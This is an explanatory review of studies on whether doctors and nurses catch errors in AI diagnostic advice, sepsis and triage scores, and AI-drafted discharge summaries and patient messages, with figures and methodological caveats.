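A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a language model may place special trust in machines, or might have accepted the same advice from anyone. The patient is affected the same way in both cases, but the reason matters for prevention, because warning doctors that AI makes mistakes addresses only the special trust in machines. A language model can also offer a diagnosis on every patient, while a colleague does so only for some.

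### A model that cited its sources

In an experiment at the German Cancer Research Center, published in August 2026, Chanda and colleagues studied errors that a language model made by itself, rather than errors written by researchers as in the study by Qazi's team. They built CORA, a system that finds relevant passages in medical texts and gives them to a language model, which answers the question and cites the passages it used. For the experiment with physicians, CORA searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and used Llama-4 Scout, an open model from Meta that a hospital can run on its own computers.

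The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each one, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer. They could then change their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened in each combination of physician and model:

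| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician's final answer was right in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. All 31 came from physicians who had been right from the start. When both were wrong at first, reading CORA's answer and its sources never led a physician to the right one. Of the 61 errors that got through, 44 were of this kind and 17 came from physicians who gave up a right answer. (The other six lost answers were ones that CORA had endorsed, so they may have been slips or second thoughts.)

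Wrong advice therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one in 2.3% of all decisions, compared with 0.2% in the lung pathology trial and about 7.5% in the mammogram experiment.

CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, more often than the physicians using it, largely because they rejected its correct advice 61 times. The physicians with CORA therefore met only the looser standard of success. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, a 2026 trial of diagnostic workflows by Everett and colleagues also found no clear advantage for physicians using AI over the AI alone.

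#### When a citation seemed to support the answer

The physicians' response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one citation supported its answer.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

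Physicians reasonably relied on the citations when judging CORA's answers. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the citations supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when most did not. A physician who accepts supported answers and doubts unsupported ones will usually do well. This approach fails when a cited passage covers the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the answer, and Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none.

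The figures for wrong advice come from 48 decisions. The 35% is based on 23 of them, so each decision shifts it by more than four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the 35% and 79% to 100% for the 92%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

It is also uncertain whether citations cause this deference. Perceived support predicts it, but the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians judged the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer. Those who were unsure of their first answer might have been readier both to see support in a passage and to switch answers, even if the citation had no effect. Some questions may also have had more plausible wrong options, and more convincing passages to go with them.

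The experiment differed from ordinary use in ways that could have raised or lowered the result. Physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, which probably made them read more carefully than they would in a clinic. The software also highlighted relevant sentences and hid the name of each guideline or textbook. A recognised name might have made a weak passage more persuasive. The experiment included only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

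### Is explained and sourced text harder to check?

A physician can check a bare label such as "malignant" only against the patient. An explanation also contains statements the physician can test, but it can be convincing even when it is wrong. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals worried about confidently worded AI errors. A surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually noticeable, for example from "the uncertainty in their voice". Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

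*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with physicians. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases after being randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with no AI, the step-by-step answer raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but both of these gains could be due to chance.

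The researchers also counted how often radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis as their own. When the explanation was also wrong, radiologists repeated the diagnosis in 30.6% of cases with the short answer and 30.4% with the step-by-step reasoning, which had three times as many words. With the list, they repeated the model's top diagnosis in 80.0% of such cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others.

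These percentages come from only a few cases, which differed between the three formats. Of the 20 cases, the model got five wrong when it gave the short answer, seven when it gave the list and four when it gave the reasoning. The list's poor result may therefore be partly due to its errors being on different patients. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

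Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was right, but one of their results casts doubt on this. Radiologists with the step-by-step version accepted correct diagnoses in 94.0% of cases when the explanation contained an error and 90.8% when it did not. If they had been checking the steps, errors should have made them less likely to accept the diagnosis. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

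#### What sources add

Unlike Chanda's study, experiments with the general public have varied explanations and sources separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers.

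People can only use sources to catch an error if they read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and attached zero, one or five citations to each answer. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Citations raised their trust in the answers even when the researchers had chosen them at random from other people's questions, although relevant citations raised it more. The experiment measured stated trust, so it can't show whether people would have acted on the answers.

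Kim's result is compatible with Chanda's, though the two seem opposed. In Chanda's experiment, no citation seemed to support CORA in about half of the decisions where it was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians almost always kept their answer in these cases, so checking the sources may well have protected them. In the other half, the sources seemed to support CORA, and most physicians deferred to it. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show whether the protection outweighed the harm.

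Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would show whether sourced text is harder to check than a bare label. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, share only its topic, or contradict it, or with no passage. No one has run this experiment with physicians, so there is no good evidence that sourced text is harder to check. There is also little evidence that physicians use the extra material to find errors they would otherwise miss.

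### Fewer errors, perhaps harder ones

All of these experiments used models well behind the best available in late 2026. This matters least for Qazi's trial, because the researchers planted the errors, so the trial tested the physicians more than it tested GPT-4o. Their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 but also planted the errors, so it can't show which mistakes that model makes on its own.

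The strength of the model matters more in Chanda's study, where the errors were the model's own. In tests without physicians, CORA answered about 13% of multiple-choice questions incorrectly with Llama-4 and 7% with GPT-5. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, the error rate was 37.8% with Llama-4 and 19.5% with GPT-5. A stronger model would therefore have given the physicians about half as many wrong answers to catch.

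The share of a better model's errors that physicians would catch depends on which errors remained. Suppose the model made 46 errors in the 736 decisions instead of 92, but mostly on harder questions, so that physicians were initially right in only 30% of those cases instead of 52%. If they kept their right answers as often as before, they would catch about nine errors, or 19%. The catch rate would fall by nearly half, but the number of uncaught errors would also fall, from 61 to 37.

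*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found 178 failures in models' reviews of 148 patients. Failures to apply knowledge to the patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors six to one. A physician can find a factual error by looking it up, but a guideline will support advice that is correct in general and wrong for this patient, so the physician has to notice what makes the patient an exception.

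Other weaknesses are not visible in a single answer. Amoei and colleagues cite studies in which models' accuracy changed when the same clinical information arrived in a different order, and in which models accepted an unsafe premise in a question instead of correcting it. A physician who reads only one answer can't tell whether a different order would have changed it.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested models on real emergency patients with chest pain and found a common pattern in their reasoning failures. The models based the diagnosis on a single test value and gave it more weight than the patient's history and the trend over time. Such an answer can quote the test result accurately, so checking the number would not reveal the mistake. Four emergency physicians in China diagnosed 307 of the cases without the models' advice and missed 33.6% of the dangerous diagnoses, with individual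 rates from 25.6% to 50.0%. They were using an unfamiliar tool, which may have lowered their performance. Still, on cases this hard, physicians often have no correct diagnosis of their own to compare with a model's wrong one.

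## Do clinicians overrule risk scores and triage levels that are wrong?

Clinicians often overrule high scores. In one group of five hospitals, they dismissed about three in four false sepsis alerts, but also three in ten correct ones. Low scores that are wrong are more dangerous, but there is far less evidence on them because most studies record only what staff do after an alert appears.

A risk score is also harder to check than a diagnosis. An AI tool that diagnoses pneumonia is wrong if the patient turns out to have heart failure. But if it gives a patient a 5% risk of sepsis and the patient develops sepsis, the score may still have been right, because five in every 100 such patients should develop it. Clinicians can tell that a score is wrong only from the outcomes of many patients, and one clinician rarely sees enough of them. Suppose a nurse looks after 20 patients with a score of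 5% and two develop sepsis, twice as many as expected. Even if the score were accurate, two or more of the 20 would develop sepsis about 26% of the time.

A clinician is justified in overruling a risk score when they know something that the score leaves out or weights wrongly, such as the danger of asthma in a pneumonia patient. A patient's later illness does not prove that the clinician should have overruled the score. A triage level is somewhat easier to check, because guidelines describe which patients belong at each level.

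### Labels that the outcomes contradicted

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians notice a wrong classification when they can see the outcomes for a whole group of patients. They used an online survey platform to recruit people who said they were doctors, and analysed the answers of 223 of them in two experiments. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

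The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, participants rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 participants) | Experiment 2 (118 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
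| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, participants withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients labelled as having low sensitivity. Treating all 30 would have produced about seven more recoveries per participant. In the second experiment, participants rated an ineffective drug almost as highly as the first group had rated an effective one.

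The participants' own choices helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. The labels would therefore have seemed right to anyone who compared total recoveries. To expose the error, participants had to compare only the patients they had treated. In the second experiment, they left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had little chance to notice that these patients recovered just as often. Real scores can also look right when they are wrong, because doctors who test mainly high-scoring patients for a disease will find it mainly in those patients.

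The experiments don't establish that participants defer more to AI than to people, because no group saw the same labels from a human source. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, which did not present the labels as coming from an AI. Participants' attitudes to AI also made no detectable difference to how often they gave the drug.

The task was also much simpler than medical practice. Participants had no patient histories or test results, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Following the labels at first was reasonable, since participants had no other information. Most still believed the labels after 60 patients, which is more worrying.

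### Misleading predictions shown to nurses

Nurses often act on a score before a physician sees the patient. In the most direct experiment on nurses, at Ohio State University, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of the risk of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

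The researchers measured how well participants' concern distinguished emergencies from other cases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that this improved by 53% to 67% when the predictions were most correct and worsened by 96% to 120% when they were most misleading. A 100% decline means that participants were equally concerned about both kinds of patient, and a larger decline means that they were more worried about the patients who were safe than about those in danger.

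Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants working without AI easily handled some of the cases on which the algorithm struggled. They therefore knew enough to reject its predictions but did not use that knowledge. Highlighting data barely helped, even when the data contradicted the prediction.

Nearly all the participants were students, and most were undergraduates. They worked from a screen, without a patient to look at or talk to. The experiment is strong evidence that a wrong prediction can sway inexperienced nurses, but it included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced ones respond.

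### What staff do with sepsis alerts

Hospital staff disagree with alerts much more readily than these participants did. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) examines a sepsis alert system at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name, and a physician or advanced practice provider can open it, see the reasons for the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. Clinicians did so for 89% of the patients with an alert. The researchers later used medical records to identify who had sepsis, and we can use their published counts to compare those findings with the clinicians' answers.

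| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis according to the records | 5,388 | 2,233 | 7,621 |
| No sepsis according to the records | 5,256 | 15,366 | 20,622 |
| Total | 10,644 | 17,599 | 28,243 |

Clinicians correctly dismissed 75% of the false alarms. But they also dismissed 29% of the alerts for patients who had sepsis, and about one in eight of all their dismissals was wrong.

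These figures are approximate. Clinicians judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so some may have been right to dismiss an alert that came before the illness developed. The figures may also miss some wrong dismissals, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from clinicians' orders for suspected infection. A patient whose doctor dismissed the alert and never ordered tests or treatment might therefore not have been counted as having sepsis.

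Henry and colleagues also examined 2,463 sepsis patients who were evaluated promptly and later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed the alerts for 712 of them (29%). They were more likely to do so during evening and night shifts, and when the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in general. An alert could help most with some of these patients, because their sepsis is hard to recognise without it. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had recently used the system were less likely to dismiss a correct alert.

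After adjustment for differences between patients, sepsis patients got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians promptly confirmed the alert. Some of this gap is probably still due to how obvious the illness was, since doctors confirm and treat obvious cases quickly. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers are entitled to revenue from the company that licenses the system.

#### Alerts sent to nurses

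In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a model that alerts nurses to possible sepsis in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and closed only 5.9% without giving a reason. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, so nurses had little reason to tire of them.

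Nurses could also answer that they suspected no infection, which was a wrong override if the patient had sepsis. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical 80-year-old man with sepsis would wait 14.5 hours from triage to antibiotics after that answer, compared with 7.7 hours if the nurse notified a doctor.

The nurse's answer probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Nurses would tend not to suspect infection in patients with few signs of it, and doctors treat such patients later anyway. The estimates are also imprecise, and the confidence intervals for the two answers overlap widely. Still, a nurse's dismissal matters because a doctor may never learn of an alert that goes only to the nurse.

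### Permission to disagree

A nurse may recognise that an alert is wrong for a patient but lack the authority to overrule it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a sepsis alert led a charge nurse in Nevada to tell a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse still told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them instead ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure.

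The woman may have had sepsis, as the alert indicated. Hart objected to the standard treatment that followed the alert, so an override can be justified even when the score is correct. This override also depended on a nurse with 14 years at the hospital being willing to refuse an instruction, and on a physician being close enough to hear.

Some overrides don't appear in the records. Many British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. NEWS is not AI, but staff use it much as they would an AI risk score. *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use* cites research in which experienced nurses altered scores to match their own judgement, or decided not to call for help when the rules required it. An altered score looks like agreement in the records, so studies that count recorded overrides will miss it.

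### Agreement between nurses and triage tools

A multisite study in *NEJM AI* compared triage in the 180 days before and the 180 days after emergency departments introduced an AI triage tool. It also compared nurses who often agreed with the tool with those who seldom did. These comparisons can show whether triage changed and whether nurses who agree more get better results, but not which overrides were justified.

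Suppose a tool recommends the right level for 90 of 100 patients. One nurse overrides only the ten wrong recommendations and gets every patient right. Another accepts those ten, overrides ten correct ones, and gets 80 right. Both agree with the tool 90% of the time, so their agreement rate doesn't show which nurse catches its errors. Nurses who agree more often may also get better results because the tool is usually right, even if they are no better at spotting its errors, as in Schoeffer and colleagues' formula.

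Other differences could also affect the comparison. Nurses who often agree with the tool may be more experienced, see more straightforward patients or work quieter shifts, and some would have chosen the same level without it. In the before-and-after comparison, staffing, crowding and the mix of illnesses may have changed. To identify justified overrides, reviewers would have to judge the right level for each patient on whom the nurse and the tool disagreed, without knowing what the tool had recommended.

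*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) lists Danaher Diagnostics as the employer of Scott Levin and Ben Steinhart. Both may therefore have a commercial interest in the results.

#### What nurses know that a model does not

Overrides can improve on a tool only if nurses are right in some of the cases it gets wrong. A study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York raises doubts that they are. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that more than 500 nurses predicted at triage which patients would need admission, over nearly 50,000 visits. Epocrates reports that the nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted and a machine-learning model identified 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

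This suggests that nurses would not make the model's admission predictions more accurate on average by routinely overruling them. But a few dangerous exceptions would hardly affect an average over 50,000 visits. Needing admission is also different from being in immediate danger.

In a smaller Hong Kong study, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) measured more directly whether triage identified patients in danger. They ran a language model on old triage notes, so no nurse saw its output. Of 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, the nurses' original triage had identified 117 (90.0%) and the model identified 124 (95.4%).

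The model missed six patients, and the nurses probably missed nearly all of them. The paper gives a P value of 0.02 for the difference between the model and the nurses. If that value comes from the standard test for two sets of ratings of the same patients, the nurses identified at most one of the six. The overlap makes sense because the model worked from the nurses' notes and could not use a warning sign that they had left out. Six patients are too few to reliably estimate how often nurses catch the model's misses, but the result suggests that nurses may be a weak check on a model that relies on their notes.

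### Patients who deteriorate with a low score

A low score affects care mainly through what staff don't do. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* explains that with NEWS, nurses measure vital signs at least twice a day, and the total score determines how soon they measure again. They therefore check a patient with a misleadingly low score less often, which delays the reading that would correct the score.

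Some illnesses also develop without affecting the score. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* cites research in which 59% of deteriorations came with abnormal vital signs, so a score based on vital signs may stay low in many of the other 41%. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes a case of delayed treatment in which none of the most widely used sepsis screening tools would have triggered an alert when the patient arrived.

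Staff can notice such patients by other means. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* cites studies in which clinicians' overall impression of a patient predicted deterioration at least as well as a scoring system. UC Davis Health tried a wearable sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, but chose not to adopt it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that nurses noticed the sickest patients much sooner than the device did. But forming an impression takes time, and *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* warns that time spent on high-scoring patients leaves less for the rest. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimated that half of the alerts from his hospital's monitoring team were false, yet staff had to assess every one.

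Staff also cannot recheck every patient without an alert. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised no alert in 437,828 of them, of which 1,772 involved sepsis. A nurse who assumed that a patient without an alert did not have sepsis would be right 99.6% of the time, and so would have little reason to stay vigilant. A patient can also have no alert because the system's prediction was too uncertain. To avoid false alarms, COMPOSER classes patients unlike those in its training data as indeterminate, and TREWS suppresses alerts that it rates as untrustworthy.

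#### The missing evidence on false reassurance

There is no good evidence on whether low scores make clinicians slower to recognise a dangerous illness than they would be without a score. Henry and colleagues studied responses to alerts, so their results don't show how long clinicians took to recognise sepsis in the 1,772 patients who had no alert. Boussina and colleagues included all sepsis patients in their main results but did not report separately on those the model had missed.

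The nearest evidence comes from an older alert that used fixed rules, described in *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection*. Among emergency patients with severe sepsis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 259 minutes if the alert fired and 417 minutes if it did not. There are at least three possible reasons for the gap:

- The patients without an alert had less obvious illness, and doctors would have treated them late anyway.
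- The alert sped up treatment for the other patients, so those without one missed a benefit but were no worse off than before.
- Staff took the lack of an alert as a sign of safety and treated these patients later than they would have without the system.

Only the third is false reassurance, and the study can't separate it from the other two. The second could still matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The AI-based intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. If the intervention caused that improvement, a patient with a wrongly low score would miss a large benefit even if no clinician was falsely reassured.

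Better average results don't rule out false reassurance either. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that electronic alerts were associated with a 22% lower risk of death. At UC San Diego, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital after COMPOSER was introduced, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. But suppose 10% of sepsis patients die without an alert system, and a new system flags 82% of all sepsis patients. If the death rate fell to 7.5% among flagged patients and rose to 12% among missed ones, the overall rate would still fall to 8.3%.

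The reported absence of harm is weak evidence too. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* covers one study of an AI triage tool in which researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found no case of compromised safety. With so few assessments, the true rate of compromised safety could be as high as 13%.

Hospitals could measure false reassurance by running a model silently before turning on its alerts. They could then compare how long patients who had the illness but a low score waited for treatment before and after staff could see the model's output. If patients waited longer afterward, and nothing else had changed, the low scores would be the likely reason. Johns Hopkins ran TREWS in the background at each hospital before activating it, to monitor the number of alerts, so it may have the data for this comparison.

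A randomised trial could do this more reliably. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had measured their effects in practice. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where about 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. If researchers also ran the model in the usual-care group of such a trial, without showing clinicians its output, they could compare the sepsis patients the model missed in each group.

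## Do clinicians catch errors in the notes, summaries and messages AI drafts for them?

Clinicians catch some kinds of errors in AI drafts much more often than others. In a trial of discharge summaries, doctors removed 82% of the unsupported statements an AI had added, but corrected only 27% of the abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly. In a simulation, physicians corrected about a third of the errors in drafted replies to patients. Most errors in drafts are minor, and human-written documents contain errors too. Few studies have compared AI drafts with the versions clinicians signed, so the catch rate in daily work is largely unknown.

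A doctor checking a drafted discharge summary has to compare it with days or weeks of records. For a visit note, the doctor may have only their memory of the conversation to check against. Omissions are even harder to catch after the doctor has seen several other patients, because the missing information isn't on the page to notice.

Some false statements are also hard to notice. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how AI scribes work, explains that they can record the right words but attribute them to the wrong speaker. The note then presents a doctor's question as something the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. It still reads naturally, and the doctor may remember hearing the words.

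### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues tested physicians' review of drafted messages in a simulation, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

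- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, the dangerous build-up of acid described earlier, as a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error. On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one fixed all four.

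Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% left each error in place, so at least four physicians must have edited each flawed draft without fixing its error.

The ketoacidosis draft was among the most dangerous, and only five physicians noticed the problem. It gave general advice about stomach viruses that would have suited many sick children. To see that it was wrong for this child, a physician had to recognise the warning signs in the original message and notice that the reply did not address them.

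In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts contained no error.

The simulation had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis without a draft. Only four drafts were flawed, so the catch rate also depends heavily on which errors the researchers used.

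Many health professionals ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. A flawed draft that nobody uses is unlikely to harm a patient, so a catch rate that counts only corrected errors would understate how well patients are protected.

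Editing an AI's reply may also take longer than writing one, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. A physician who uses drafts to save time therefore has a reason to edit them lightly.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

The best evidence on signed documents comes from a randomised trial posted on medRxiv in October 2026, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Staff prepared their discharge documents from either a standard template or a draft by an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, including 58 in the AI group.

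The researchers could calculate catch rates because they counted errors in the drafts and then checked which ones the doctors had fixed.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Fixed by the doctor | Catch rate (approximate 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% (61% to 93%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% (13% to 48%) |

The intervals assume that errors are independent, although some drafts may have contained several. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The combined catch rate of 55% alone would not have shown the gap.

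Doctors probably noticed the additions because they had seen the child and knew the added details had never come up. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A doctor who knows which one the patient has may skim the full term without noticing that it names the other disease. The next doctor, who doesn't know the patient, would then see only the wrong term.

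No discrepancy in the final physician-facing records of either group was rated seriously consequential. Families in both groups understood the discharge information about equally well. The trial therefore found no sign that patients were worse off with AI drafts, even though doctors missed at least 20 of the errors. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of seriously consequential discrepancies could be as high as about 5%. The trial took place at one hospital and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

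### Why edit counts do not measure safety

Doctors in the trial edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%) but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place. An edit count includes only what the reviewer chose to change, not the errors they overlooked, so someone else has to find the errors in the draft before a catch rate can be calculated.

Researchers nevertheless often count edits, partly because software can do it automatically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that studies of drafted replies commonly measure message length and edit distance, roughly how much the text changed between the draft and the final version.

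Many edits don't correct an AI error. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed notes from 30,000 patient encounters in more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the AI's inputs did not support. A doctor might have added a recent laboratory result, for example, or something a colleague mentioned in the corridor. Such additions can make a note safer, but they don't show that the doctor checked what the AI wrote. Most of the researchers are affiliated with Abridge, which makes AI scribes.

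Jeong and colleagues also separate clinical edits from changes to formatting and style. They make a second distinction between changes that most clinicians would want and personal preferences. Two doctors could edit equally accurate drafts by very different amounts because one prefers bullet points and the other prefers paragraphs.

Clinicians edit clinical content more often than style. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, researchers compared drafts with edited text from 200 encounters. The most common edits concerned orders such as laboratory tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), while 7.2% concerned language style. But a clinical edit may add specialist detail or shorten the text instead of correcting a mistake. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that scrutiny from insurers and lawyers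 also leads clinicians to rewrite notes.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Changing "denies chest pain" to "reports chest pain" replaces one word but could change the patient's treatment, while reordering a whole section may not affect it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of AI drafts, they added hedging more often than they removed it. Adding a word such as "possible" barely changes the edit distance, but it may keep the next doctor from treating a guess as a confirmed diagnosis.

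Time spent editing has the same weakness. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling were more frequent and took the most time overall. A hospital that tracked only total editing time would therefore mostly be measuring scheduling edits.

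A fall in edits is also ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or clinicians may have stopped reading closely.

### Errors that physicians report themselves

A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, *Physician Reported Safety Outcomes*, asked physicians to judge the harm that AI drafts could cause. It covered 384 discharges from one academic hospital unit. Each night MedAgentBrief, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays and emailed them to the physicians. The physicians used some of the AI's text in 219 discharges (57.0%).

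They gave feedback on 100 of the 1,274 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They judged that 88 of the 100 had no potential for harm if sent unedited, and that one would probably have caused moderate harm. They reported no potential for severe harm.

These ratings suggest that a typical draft is fairly safe, but they don't measure how well the physicians reviewed it. Physicians can report only the errors they notice, so the true number of omissions may be higher than 25. They also rated drafts for 40.2% of the discharges in which they used the AI's text, but for only 7.3% of those in which they did not, so any drafts they rejected because of errors would mostly be missing from the ratings.

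Epocrates reports that many of the missing facts were either events that happened after the overnight draft or laboratory and pathology data stored outside the clinical notes. Others were details that the model had not identified as important. A physician who saw the patient that morning can easily add the latest events. Omitting a pathology result filed elsewhere is more dangerous, because the physician may not know about it.

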